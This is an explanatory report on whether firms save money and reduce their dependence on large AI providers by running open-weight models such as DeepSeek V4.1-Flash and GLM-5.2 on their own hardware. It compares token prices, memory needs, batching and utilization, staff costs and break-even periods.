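# Running open-weight AI models locally: can it reduce firms' dependence on large AI providers?

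## What are the options, and what does depending on an AI provider mean?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and writes more of it. Firms use these models to answer customers, write software, summarise documents and carry out longer office tasks. Most firms send text over the internet to a large AI provider, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which runs the model and charges by the amount of text that goes in and comes out. These providers' leading models are closed, so customers can use them but never hold a copy. Other developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download as a set of files and use under the terms of a licence. A firm can run an open-weight model on hardware it controls, which is called local deployment or self-hosting, or pay a third company to run it.

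Firms are interested in open-weight models mainly because of price, but many also hope to depend less on a few large providers. Whether they can depends on which option they choose and what kind of dependence worries them.

### Tokens, APIs and prompt caching

Sellers charge by the token and quote prices per million tokens. *Models & Pricing*, the price page of DeepSeek, a Chinese maker of open-weight models, defines a token as the smallest unit of text a model recognises, which can be a word, a number or even a punctuation mark. The buyer's software sends a request (the prompt) to the seller's machines and receives the reply through an interface called an API, so the buyer doesn't have to install a model or maintain servers.

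Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that sellers charge separately for the tokens in the prompt, the tokens in the reply and, with some models, the extra tokens that a model produces while working out its answer. Reply tokens cost more than prompt tokens because the model writes them one step at a time, whereas it reads a prompt in a single pass. Cached tokens are the cheapest because prompt caching lets the seller's machines reuse stored results for text they have already processed, instead of computing them again.

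The discount matters most for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps. Franzen (2026) points out in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* that an agent may reread the same code, instructions and conversation at every step. Outside peak hours, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash costs $0.15 per million prompt tokens, or $0.003 if they are cached, and $0.60 per million reply tokens. At these prices, a step that sends 100,000 old tokens and 2,000 new ones and gets 1,000 back costs about 1.6 cents without caching and 0.12 cents with it, a thirteenfold difference. A firm comparing paying by the token with running a model itself therefore needs to know how much of its input repeats.

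### From the model maker to the buyer

Demirer and colleagues describe the market as a chain that runs from model makers through hosting companies and marketplaces to buyers. Makers train the models. Hosting companies operate the processors that run them. Some hosts are the big cloud platforms (Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud), while others, such as Together AI and Groq, do little besides hosting. Marketplaces put many models behind one API and can send each request to the cheapest or fastest host. The best known, OpenRouter, charges a 5.5% fee when a customer buys credit. A single company can fill several of these roles. Google, for example, makes, hosts and sells its own models.

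A closed model can have several sellers too. Anthropic offers its Claude models on its own platform and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but it controls the terms and the price. A company that publishes its model's weights gives up that control, because any company with enough processors can sell the same model. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a comparison page, listed 31 hosts for that model in early October. Hosts charge different prices for the same weights. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, an entry in Merge's catalogue for developers, listed a million reply tokens at $0.60 from DeepSeek, $0.66 from Fireworks AI and $1.20 from Baseten.

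Open-weight models may be only partly open. Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, notes that their makers do not necessarily publish the training data, source code or methods, and that some licences restrict commercial use. Firms also find these models through platforms that other companies own. The payments company Stripe bought OpenRouter in August 2026 for $7.5 billion, and in September the chipmaker Nvidia paid nearly $13 billion for Hugging Face, the site from which most firms download open weights.

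### Four ways to buy

A firm choosing a model today has four basic options, and they differ in who controls what.

| Way to buy | Who sets the price | Who handles the data | Who chooses the model version | Who controls the machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model by API | The maker | The maker or its cloud partner | The maker | The maker or its cloud partner |
| Hosted open model by API | The host, against rival hosts | The host | The host, though the firm can take the same weights elsewhere | The host |
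| Open model on rented processors | The cloud company, by the hour | The firm, on the cloud company's premises | The firm | The cloud company owns them; the firm operates them |
| Open model on owned hardware | Hardware sellers at purchase, then power and staff costs | The firm | The firm | The firm |

The biggest change is from paying a host by the token to renting processors by the hour. A firm that rents or owns processors pays for them even when they are idle, unlike one that pays by the token, but it decides which model runs, how long it runs and what records are kept of its use. Only rented processors and owned hardware count as local deployment, and only ownership removes the cloud company.

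Open-model use can therefore rise without a rise in local deployment. Gillin reports that open-weight models' share of the tokens passing through the gateway of Vercel, a platform for software developers, rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. A gateway passes requests on to companies that run models, so the increase reflects a move towards hosted open models. Local deployment may have grown too, but the figure doesn't include models running inside a firm's own network.

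### How DeepSeek made this a business question

Open-weight models existed well before 2025, and Meta's Llama family was the best known. Finance departments began to consider them when DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. In its release note of 20 January 2025, DeepSeek (2025) claimed that R1 performed on a par with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. It published R1 under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive in software, with the invitation "Distill & commercialize freely!" Distilling means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. DeepSeek released six small models distilled from R1 alongside it, and claimed that two of them, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, matched OpenAI's o1-mini. Parameters are the numbers that a model learns in training, and their count largely determines how much memory it needs. A firm could buy R1 from DeepSeek at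 $2.19 per million reply tokens, look for another host, or try one of the smaller versions on a modest server.

A series of updates followed through 2025, and on 24 April 2026 DeepSeek (2026) released a preview of V4 in two sizes, V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Flash with 284 billion. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, 49 billion in V4-Pro and 13 billion in V4-Flash. This design reduces computation but not memory use, because the whole model must be loaded to run.

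By June, the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that American firms were beginning to move work to DeepSeek and other Chinese open models. According to a Chinese summary of that report, 智东西's *OpenAI、Anthropic急了？* (2026), Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5 cost more than 50 times as much per token as DeepSeek's V4-Pro at the time. DeepSeek has since raised V4-Pro's price, so that ratio is out of date.

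On 10 September, DeepSeek replaced V4-Flash with V4.1-Flash, which has a new design and 552 billion parameters (DeepSeek, 2026). It released an improved version, V4.1-Flash-1017, on 17 October (DeepSeek, 2026), and the model card on Hugging Face lists the licence as MIT. V4-Pro has the same licence, according to *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026), a guide by Yotta Labs, which rents out processors and resells DeepSeek's models. The table shows DeepSeek's own API prices in dollars per million tokens, with the off-peak rate before the peak rate.

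| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Cached input | Uncached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4.1-Flash-1017 | 552 billion | 8 billion reading, 16 billion writing | 0.003 / 0.006 | 0.15 / 0.30 | 0.60 / 1.20 |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 0.022 / 0.044 | 0.66 / 1.32 | 1.98 / 3.96 |

Peak hours follow the Beijing working day, from 01:00 to 04:00 and from 06:00 to 10:00 UTC on weekdays. A firm in New York pays the lower rate throughout its office hours, while one in Paris pays the higher rate for most of the morning. Open models are not always the cheapest. Yotta Labs lists OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output. Both prices are lower than V4.1-Flash's, but Luna costs more for cached input.

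DeepSeek's main Chinese rivals are Kimi from Moonshot AI, GLM from Zhipu and Qwen from Alibaba. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports an August comparison on tasks from finance, law, healthcare and other professions, in which Kimi K3 scored above DeepSeek's V4-Flash and GLM-5.2 scored slightly below it. American open-weight model families include Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Nvidia's Nemotron, so a firm can stop using a large provider's API and still run one of its models.

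### Five parts of dependence

Dependence on an AI provider has five parts: exposure to price rises, loss of access or forced changes of model, exposure of data, reliance on one supplier's capability, and the cost of switching providers. A firm can reduce one and increase another. DeepSeek's customers faced several of these during 2026 even though they were using open models.

Price is the easiest to observe. Earlier in the year, DeepSeek listed V4-Pro at $0.87 per million output tokens. Its September price list charges about $2.00 off-peak and $4.00 at peak, and says DeepSeek "reserves the right to adjust" prices. Customers of a closed model would have had to pay the increase or change models. V4-Pro's users could take the same weights to another host, but this only partly avoided the increase. Yotta Labs charges a flat $2.97 for output, which is less than DeepSeek's peak price but more than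 its off-peak price. The change would not have affected a firm running V4-Pro on its own hardware, because it had already paid for its capacity.

A firm can lose access to a model without being cut off by its supplier. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) records that the API name "deepseek-chat" pointed to six successive models between March 2025 and April 2026, and that DeepSeek then scheduled the name for retirement in July. Software that used the name kept working through these changes, but with a different model each time. In September DeepSeek also announced that it would send all requests for V4-Pro to a different model, V4.1-Flash. It dropped the plan on 11 September, before it took effect, in response to users' demands, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek将继续提供V4 Pro API调用服务* (2026). Those users had grounds to object, because in DeepSeek's own tests, as reported by Yotta Labs, the September version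 of V4.1-Flash scored lower than V4-Pro on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions (36.8 against 42.7), though it scored higher on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark (74.2 against 62.7).

A provider can also change a model without notice. *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (快科技, 2026) reports that in November a developer reran a private set of 50 tasks on the V4-Pro API and saw the number solved rise from 24 to 32. It infers that DeepSeek was quietly testing the coming V4.1-Pro on live traffic. One developer's test is weak evidence, but even an unannounced improvement would be a problem for a bank or hospital that must document which model produced a decision. The same report mentions two brief outages of DeepSeek's service within a week. Downloaded weights do not change until the firm replaces them, and the firm can keep using them during a DeepSeek outage.

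Data exposure depends on whose machines process the prompt. A firm that wants to use DeepSeek's model without sending documents to DeepSeek can choose another host. Some hosts offer not to keep the data they process, and Merge's catalogue lists V4.1-Flash as available with zero data retention. The buyer has little means of checking that the host keeps this contractual promise. A firm that runs the model on its own hardware can keep its documents on site.

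Running models locally does least to reduce a firm's reliance on a supplier's capability. If only one company's model can do a job, the firm must buy from that company on its terms. According to 智东西, researchers estimated in June that the best closed models were four to six months ahead on complex tasks. A gap remained in October, when Yotta Labs listed scores of 42.3 for V4.1-Flash-1017 and 57.9 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of multi-step work at a computer's command line. How much this matters depends on the work, since sorting invoices does not require the model that leads on hard engineering tasks. A firm using open weights also relies on their maker for improvements, because the files it has downloaded will not improve and only the maker can decide whether to publish the next version.

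Switching a program to another model has become easier. DeepSeek's API accepts requests in the formats that OpenAI and Anthropic use, and the standard software for running its models locally also accepts OpenAI's format, so redirecting a program may take little more than a new address and model name. The firm still has to test the new model on its own work and rewrite prompts that suited the old one. It may also lose services that the provider offers alongside the model. For example, DeepSeek sells web search through its API at $0.75 per 1,000 calls, but the downloadable weights do not include its search engine.

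Owning hardware also creates a switching cost. V4-Flash fitted on two of Nvidia's H200 processors, according to Yotta Labs, but V4.1-Flash needs about three times as much memory and, in practice, a machine with eight. A firm that bought a two-processor server in August could keep running the old model for as long as it liked, but would have to buy or rent more processors to run DeepSeek's new one in September.

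## What does it cost to run an open-weight model on your own hardware?

A firm that runs its own model either rents machines by the hour or buys them and spreads the price over their working life. Either way, each machine has an hourly cost, so the cost per token depends on how many tokens the machine produces in an hour. That number can vary more than thirtyfold on identical hardware, depending on how the language model uses memory and how many requests arrive at once.

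### Fitting the model into memory

Language models run on graphics processors, which do thousands of calculations at once and have their own fast memory. The model's parameters have to be stored in that memory because the processor reads them again for every token it generates. Each parameter takes two bytes in the common 16-bit format, one byte in 8-bit and half a byte in 4-bit.

GLM-5.2, Zhipu's open-weight model, has 753 billion parameters, so it needs about 1,506 GB of memory in 16-bit form. Quantization, which stores parameters in fewer bits, should reduce this to 377 GB at 4 bits. The 4-bit version described in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) takes about 465 GB, because its format adds a one-byte scaling factor for every 16 parameters (47 GB in all) and some parts of the model probably remain at higher precision. The Taiwanese electronics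 manufacturer Pegatron runs this version on four Nvidia B200 processors with about 186 GB of memory each. That leaves roughly 280 GB of the 744 GB total for processing requests. Without quantization, the model would need more than eight B200s.

DeepSeek's latest model, V4.1-Flash-1017, has 552 billion parameters in its main network and another 196 billion in a lookup table called Engram. The model reads only a few rows of the table for each token, so the table can stay on a solid-state drive. Unsloth, which publishes compressed versions of open models, lists the version that loses no quality at 508 GB in its guide to running the model locally. The main network takes up 306 GB of that and the table 203 GB. Four B200s would hold both, with about 236 GB to spare. If the table stays on the drive, two B200s would hold the main network, with only 66 GB left for requests.

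Quantizing this model to 4 bits saves little space because the main network already averages about 4.4 bits per parameter. Unsloth's 4-bit version is only 8 GB smaller than the lossless one. Its 1-bit version shrinks the main network to 140 GB, but the most likely next token it predicts matches the original's only 88% of the time.

The spare memory holds the key-value cache, which is the processed text that prompt caching reuses. The cache grows with the text, so its size per token limits how many long requests a machine can handle at once. In V4.1-Flash, the main part of the cache takes 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of what V4-Flash needs and 1/437 of what DeepSeek's first model needed. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, that is about 89 MB, compared with 39 GB for the first model.

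### Reading, writing and batching

How fast a model can process a prompt depends on how quickly the processor can do arithmetic. The speed of generating a reply is limited by the memory instead, because the processor must fetch all the parameters in use from memory for every new token.

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, takes up 16 GB in 16-bit form, and a processor serving a single user must read all of it from memory to write each token. The Nvidia H100 processors tested in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (Patil, 2026) can read about 3,900 GB a second. One of them could therefore write at most about 240 tokens a second for that user, and most of its arithmetic units would sit idle.

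Batching lets the processor fetch the parameters once and use them to generate the next token of many replies. With enough requests, the same processor produced 6,238 tokens a second in Patil's tests, over 25 times the single-user limit. Batching also slows individual replies. As the load rose from one request a second to 200, the time per token for the slowest 1% of requests rose from 7 to 77 milliseconds.

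Mixture-of-experts models gain less from small batches and need large ones to reach their full advantage. GLM-5.2 uses only 40 billion of its 753 billion parameters for each token, but different tokens need different groups of parameters, called experts, so with a small batch the processor may fetch many experts for only one or two tokens each.

Patil's results show that the number of active parameters affects cost but doesn't reliably predict it. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token. At full load in 8-bit form, it cost $0.21 per million output tokens, slightly less than the much smaller Llama at $0.24. In 16-bit form, Llama was cheaper, at $0.31 compared with $0.36 for Qwen.

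Quantization saves memory and also increases speed, because the processor has fewer bytes to fetch. Going from 16 to 8 bits raised peak output by 31% for Llama and 74% for Qwen. But the processor has to support the format. Nvidia's older A100 has no circuits for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, and the same change made Llama 17% more expensive to run on it.

Large services can also read prompts on one group of machines and write replies on another, as DeepSeek does, and enlarge either group as demand changes. A firm with one server does both on the same processors, so reading long prompts delays the writing of replies. When Patil lengthened prompts from 512 to 4,096 tokens and replies from 256 to 1,024, each output token cost 2.4 to 2.7 times as much at 25 requests a second.

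### From tokens per second to dollars

The basic formula divides the hourly price of the hardware by the tokens it produces in an hour:

**cost per million output tokens = hourly hardware price × 1,000,000 ÷ (3,600 × output tokens per second)**

The tokens-per-second figure must be the rate the machine achieves in use, which may be far below its maximum. Patil, an independent researcher, measured the difference on a Microsoft Azure server with two H100 GPUs, rented at a list price of $13.96 an hour. The 42 test runs covered three models, each in 16-bit and 8-bit form, at seven request rates from one to 200 a second. Every prompt had 512 tokens and every reply had 256. Each run began with 100 warm-up requests, followed by 500 measured ones.

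The third model was Mixtral 8x7B, an older mixture-of-experts model from the French company Mistral that uses 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters per token. The table gives the cost in dollars per million output tokens. For the middle column, 99% of requests must get their first token within 300 milliseconds and then average no more than 50 milliseconds per token.

| Model and format | One request a second | Highest tested load within the time limits | Full load |
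|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 16-bit | 7.60 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit | 7.60 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 16-bit | about 7.60 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 8-bit | about 7.60 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, 16-bit | 15.25 | 1.67 | 0.87 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, 8-bit | about 15.20 | 0.73 | 0.52 |

For example, Mixtral in 16-bit form used both processors, so it cost $13.96 an hour to run. At one request a second, with replies of 256 tokens, the server had only about 256 tokens a second to write, or 921,600 an hour. That works out to $15.15 per million tokens, close to the $15.25 that Patil measured. At 25 requests a second, the server wrote about 4,450 tokens a second, or 16 million an hour, and the cost fell to $0.87 per million tokens.

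A business could not offer that $0.87 service for long. Twenty-five requests a second call for 6,400 tokens a second, more than the server can write, so users wait in a growing queue. To stay within the time limits, Patil had to cut the load to 10 requests a second, which raised the cost to $1.67.

The figures for Llama and Qwen also depend on Patil's assumption that a firm would pay only half the rent, since each model ran on one of the server's two processors. A firm that rented the whole server and left one processor idle would pay twice as much per token.

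### Why a firm cannot assume its utilization

Utilization is the number of tokens a machine produces divided by the most it could produce in the same time. At one request a second, Llama produced 255 tokens a second out of a possible 6,238. Its utilization was 4%, so each token cost about 24 times as much as at full load. Patil reviewed more than 15 public cost calculators and found that they use a utilization figure entered by the user, a preset or 100%. A firm can choose the machine, the model and the format, but its utilization then depends on how often people and programs send requests.

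One request a second is a fair amount of traffic for an office, equivalent to 600 employees each sending 50 requests over an eight-hour day. If a firm paid for the Mixtral server for all 168 hours of the week but used it for only 40, the cost would rise from $15.25 to about $64 per million output tokens.

The firm could switch off a rented server in the evening, save up work such as document processing to run overnight, or put several departments on one machine. These all raise utilization, but they require work that can wait or departments that can share a model. Software agents may also raise utilization by sending many more requests than people do.

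A firm also has to pay for enough processors to hold one full copy of the model, however few requests it handles. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many processors are needed to hold one copy and multiplies that by the number of copies needed to meet demand, rounding up both numbers. It applies this calculation to a company security team that receives 1,000 alerts a day, of which 208 reach an analyst. The processors cost more than the analysts' time that the model saved. The calculation overstates the hardware needed because it leaves out batching (processing several requests together) and assumes 16-bit parameters, but even with batching, a firm would still have to pay for the first copy.

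Patil's exact prices will not carry over to a new deployment. The largest model tested has about one-sixteenth of GLM-5.2's parameters. The prompts were random tokens of fixed length, and the main tests had prompt caching turned off. When Patil used prompts with shared openings and turned caching on, the cost fell by 20 to 22% at 100 requests a second but hardly changed at 10 or fewer. The hardware prices are cloud list prices, and Patil estimates that reserved or interruptible machines cost 30 to 70% as much. The results also depend on the serving software. The 16-bit Llama cost 24 times as much at low load as at full load with vLLM, the open-source program used in the main tests, but 12 times as much with SGLang, a rival program.

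The overall pattern is better supported. Patil repeated the tests on A100s, and costs still varied by a factor of 7 to 11 depending on the load. Prompts of varying length made the difference larger, and burstier traffic barely affected it.

For a model of current size, Peng and colleagues put the cost of Pegatron's share of a GLM server at $2.83 per million tokens. This figure includes both prompt and reply tokens, so it is not comparable with Patil's figure.

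### Small models on consumer cards

Smaller models don't need data-centre processors. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (Knoop and Holtmann, 2026) tested four open-weight models with 8 to 27 billion parameters on Nvidia gaming graphics cards, in 79 combinations of model, card, format and workload. The best card was the RTX 5090, which has 32 GB of memory and a list price of $2,000.

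Their headline cost is $0.001 to $0.04 per million tokens, which they describe as 40 to 200 times cheaper than budget models bought by API. That figure covers only electricity, at $0.12 per kilowatt-hour, while an API price also covers the provider's hardware and staff. Including the price of the card, spread over two years, raises their estimate to about $0.02 to $0.09. The budget models in their comparison cost about $0.19 to $0.23, or roughly two to twelve times as much.

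Even the higher estimate is low for some kinds of work. The hardware cost of a $2,000 card is 11.4 cents an hour over two years of continuous use. The table shows the cost in dollars per million output tokens at that rate, based on the speeds Knoop and Holtmann measured for Qwen3-8B in 4-bit form on one RTX 5090.

| Work | Tokens per second | Electricity | Card, if never idle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
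| Short prompts, 128 requests at once | 6,894 | 0.0015 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| Prompts of about 8,000 tokens | 411 | 0.029 | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| Prompts of about 32,000 tokens | 94 | 0.138 | 0.337 | 0.475 |

Answering questions about long documents costs around 75 times as much per output token as running a busy chat service, because the card spends most of its time processing the documents. If the card were busy only a tenth of the time, its share of the cost would be ten times as high, or $3.37 per million tokens in the last row.

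The table still leaves out the rest of the computer. Knoop and Holtmann measured only the card's power use and estimate that the main processor, memory and cooling add 20 to 40%. Electricity also costs more in much of Europe. They put the price in Germany and Italy at up to $0.40 per kilowatt-hour, over three times their baseline.

In these tests, quantizing Qwen3-8B to 4 bits made it 58% faster than the 16-bit version with 8,000-token prompts and cut its energy use per token by 41%. It lost about two percentage points on three standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and common sense, while Google's Gemma3-12B lost about four points on the knowledge test. Such tests may understate the loss of accuracy in longer work because, as Peng and colleagues point out, an agent takes many steps to finish a task, and small errors can compound.

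### What a large service gets from its hardware

*DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview* (2025) gives a rare view of the opposite extreme, a provider serving millions of users. It covers 24 hours of DeepSeek's own service in late February 2025. The figures are out of date because both the models and the processors have changed, but they show what a provider can achieve by pooling that much demand.

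Over one day, DeepSeek used an average of 1,814 of Nvidia's H800 processors, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. They handled 608 billion prompt tokens, 56% of them from cache, and wrote 168 billion reply tokens. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per processor-hour, which put the day's cost at $87,072, or $0.52 per million reply tokens, including the cost of reading the prompts.

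Cheap hardware explains much of DeepSeek's lower cost. At the $6.98 an hour that Patil paid for each H100, DeepSeek's cost would have been about $1.81 per million tokens, slightly more than Mixtral's $1.67 within the time limits. But DeepSeek was running models with 671 billion parameters, 14 times as many as Mixtral, and its prompts were longer relative to the replies. Having a large pool of users removed most of the extra cost of running a much bigger model.

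If DeepSeek had charged R1's full price for every token, it would have taken in $562,027 that day, a theoretical profit of 545% on the cost of the processors. It said its real revenue was much lower because V3 was cheaper than R1, its website and app were free, and it gave discounts at night. The calculation also left out the costs of staff and of training the models.

A typical firm could not copy the methods behind this result. To generate text, DeepSeek spread the experts of one model over 144 processors, so that each expert received tokens from a very large number of users. It also moved machines to research and training at night, when demand fell. A firm with one server and no research department has no comparable overnight work for it.

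More recent figures are harder to find. When DeepSeek (2026) announced V4.1-Flash in September, it said the new design let it serve more users at lower cost, but gave no figures for throughput or margin. Its off-peak discount is meant to balance demand, so even a service of its size has spare capacity at off-peak times. DeepSeek also invited firms planning a deployment of 2,000 processors and a storage cluster to get in touch. Its own entire service was about that size in February 2025.

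### Costs outside the formula

The formula covers the hardware and, for a rented machine, its power and cooling. A firm's total cost of ownership also includes several other expenses, some of which can exceed the hardware bill.

**Spare capacity.** A machine that must answer quickly cannot run at full load. In Patil's tests, meeting response-time limits raised the cost per token by 13% to 91%, depending on the model. A firm that cannot tolerate an outage also needs a second machine. If the two share the work, each runs at half the utilization of a single machine doing it all.

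Processors that share a model must constantly exchange results, so adding more brings diminishing returns. When Patil moved Mixtral from two A100s to four, the rent doubled but output rose by only a third, so each token cost 50% more. Knoop and Holtmann found that a second card could even reduce output: in a test with 64 simultaneous requests that switched between specialised versions of a model, two RTX 5090s produced 1,492 tokens a second, while one produced 1,683. It's usually cheaper to use the fewest processors that can hold the model and meet the time limits, and to add a separate copy of the model when demand grows.

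**Upgrades.** Knoop and Holtmann spread the price of a card over two years, while Casoria and colleagues write off equipment over three because it becomes outdated quickly. Spreading the same purchase over two years instead of three makes it cost 50% more per hour. New models come out much more often than every two years. DeepSeek lists five releases between 24 April and 17 October 2026. A firm can ignore most of them, but adopting one means running new tests and perhaps buying more hardware.

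**Security.** A firm that keeps its documents on site has to protect the server itself, which means controlling who can use the model, keeping records and installing fixes for the serving software. As a guide to the cost of that work, Casoria and colleagues use official US wage data for May 2025. With benefits and payroll taxes, an information security analyst costs an employer about $52 an hour at the lower end of the pay scale, $89 at the median and $112 at the 75th percentile.

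**Staff.** Someone also has to install the model, monitor its performance and repair it when it fails. The median for security analysts gives a rough idea of the cost, though engineers who run models may earn more or less. At $89 an hour, one full-time employee costs about $185,000 a year. Renting Patil's two-processor server around the clock costs about $122,000 a year at list price. If it runs Mixtral at a constant 10 requests a second, the server costs $1.67 per million output tokens. A half-time engineer would add about $1.26 to that, and a full-time one about $2.52. Round-the-clock cover would take at least four people, who would together cost about six times as much as the server.

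## When is running the model yourself cheaper than paying by the token?

Running a model locally saves money if the API bill it replaces is larger than the cost of the machine and the people who maintain it. Published estimates of how long a firm takes to recover its outlay range from about nine days to almost six years. Differences in model size and in the API used for comparison explain part of that range.

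### The break-even formula

Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, use a simple formula:

**months to break even = hardware cost ÷ (monthly API bill avoided − monthly electricity cost)**

The avoided bill is what a closed model's provider would charge for all the tokens the machine can process in a month of working hours. Pan and colleagues applied the formula to nine open-weight models and five closed ones. They priced Nvidia's A100 processor at $15,000, the RTX 5090 gaming card at $2,000 and electricity at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour.

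| Open models | Hardware | Hardware cost | Months to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (24 to 32 billion parameters) | One RTX 5090 | $2,000 | 0.3 to 3 |
| Medium (70 to 120 billion) | One or two A100s | $15,000 to $30,000 | 2.3 to 34 |
| Large (235 billion to 1 trillion) | 4 to 16 A100s | $60,000 to $240,000 | 4.3 to 69.3 |

Most of the variation within each row comes from the closed model's price. Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2, which has a trillion parameters, breaks even in 8.7 months against Claude 4 Opus, which costs $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. It takes 69.3 months to break even against OpenAI's GPT-5, which costs $1.25 and $10. GPT-5 scored higher than Claude 4 Opus on all four of the tests that Pan and colleagues used to compare quality. A firm that trusted those tests would already have been paying for GPT-5, so the relevant figure is 69.3 months.

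### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the machine is fully used throughout working hours, which few firms could manage. Pan and colleagues recommend small models to firms that use fewer than 10 million tokens a month, and cite break-even times of 0.3 to 3 months. But those times apply to a card handling 95 to 127 million tokens a month. EXAONE 4.0 32B, a small model from the Korean company LG, breaks even against GPT-5 in 2.3 months at full use. A firm using 10 million tokens a month would avoid only $71 a month in GPT-5 charges, so it would take about 29 months to break even.

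The hardware cost covers only the processors, not the servers or the network that connects them. At 8 bits per parameter, EXAONE fills all 32 GB of the card's memory and leaves no room for the key-value cache, so the firm would have to compress the model further or buy a second card.

The formula also assumes two output tokens for every input token, although most business use involves more input than output. On the day in 2025 for which DeepSeek published figures, its service processed 3.6 input tokens for each output token. Since output tokens cost more, the assumption overstates the bill that the firm avoids. With three input tokens per output token, Kimi-K2 would take 16 months to break even against Claude 4 Opus, rather than 8.7.

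Pan and colleagues' assumption about speed errs in the opposite direction. They assume that sixteen A100s produce only 800 tokens a second and that one RTX 5090 produces 150 to 200, which look like the speeds of machines serving a few requests at a time. Knoop and Holtmann measured almost 6,900 tokens a second on an RTX 5090 with a smaller model and 128 simultaneous requests. A firm with that much demand would recover its money much sooner than the formula predicts.

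Staff costs can outweigh all of this. Pan and colleagues leave them for future work, but at the security-analyst wage used earlier, a half-time engineer costs about $7,700 a month.

### One case at current prices

Anthropic has since cut the price of its Opus models twice. The first cut brought Opus 4.5 to $5 and $25, a third of the earlier price, according to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*. Finout (2026) lists the same price for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The second cut brought the current model to $4 and $20, according to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5*.

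The table applies these prices to Kimi-K2 on $240,000 of hardware, keeping Pan and colleagues' other assumptions. The machine handles 507 million tokens a month and uses about $169 of electricity. The last row replaces the closed model with GLM-5.2, a much newer open-weight model, at the price its maker Zhipu charges.

| API the firm would otherwise use | Input / output price | Monthly bill avoided | Months to break even | With a half-time engineer |
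|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | $15 / $75 | $27,879 | 8.7 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5 / $25 | $9,293 | 26 | 170 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $7,435 | 33 | Never |
| GLM-5.2 from Zhipu | $1.40 / $4.40 | $1,723 | 154 | Never |

A firm that bought this hardware expecting to recover its cost in nine months would now need almost three years, even with no staff costs. Anthropic estimates that typical work costs 40% less on Opus 5.5 than on Opus 5, partly because the newer model uses fewer tokens. If the same saving applied to this firm's work, breaking even would take about 44 months.

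Further price cuts could prevent a machine from ever paying for itself. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that the price of mid-range models halved every 1.55 years between 2020 and 2026, and that of cheap models every 1.10 years. If a monthly bill shrinks at a steady rate, all future bills add up to a finite sum, equal to the current bill times the half-life in months, divided by 0.693. For a mid-range model, that sum is about 27 times the current monthly bill. A machine that would pay for itself in 12 months at current prices would therefore take 16, one that would take 20 months would take 37, and one that would take more than 27 would never pay for itself. For cheap models, the limit is 19 months.

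These limits are only a rough guide, because Du's trend lines explain 31% of the variation in prices for mid-range models and 19% for cheap ones. Prices for the most expensive models follow no steady trend. Prices can also rise, as DeepSeek's did this year. Still, a firm that buys hardware is betting that the API price won't fall too far before it recovers its money.

### Comparing with a hosted copy of the same model

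A firm willing to run GLM-5.2 itself could instead pay a provider by the token to use it. Many cost studies compare local deployment only with closed models, so they count savings from using an open model as savings from running it locally.

Suppose a firm runs the 4-bit version of GLM-5.2 on four B200 processors, as Pegatron does, but rents the processors. GMI Cloud, which rents out processors, listed the B200 from $4.00 an hour in the summer of 2026. At that price, four cost $16 an hour, or $11,520 for a 720-hour month.

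*Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that Zhipu's own price is $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. With three input tokens for each output token and no prompt caching, the average is (3 × $1.40 + $4.40) ÷ 4, or $2.15 per million. Dividing the monthly cost of $11,520 by $2.15 gives a break-even volume of about 5.4 billion tokens a month. With Opus 4.8, the average price is $10 per million and the break-even volume is about 1.2 billion tokens a month.

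Other hosts charge less than Zhipu. One of them, DeepInfra, gives list prices of $0.75 and $2.40, temporarily reduced to $0.5625 and $1.80, in its guide *GLM-5.2 Pricing, Benchmarks, and Cost Comparison* (2026).

| API the firm would otherwise use | Average price per million tokens | Break-even volume per month | Average tokens per second, day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $10.00 | 1.2 billion | 440 |
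| Claude Opus 5.5 | $8.00 | 1.4 billion | 560 |
| GLM-5.2 from Zhipu | $2.15 | 5.4 billion | 2,070 |
| GLM-5.2 from DeepInfra, list price | $1.16 | 9.9 billion | 3,820 |
| GLM-5.2 from DeepInfra, reduced price | $0.87 | 13.2 billion | 5,100 |

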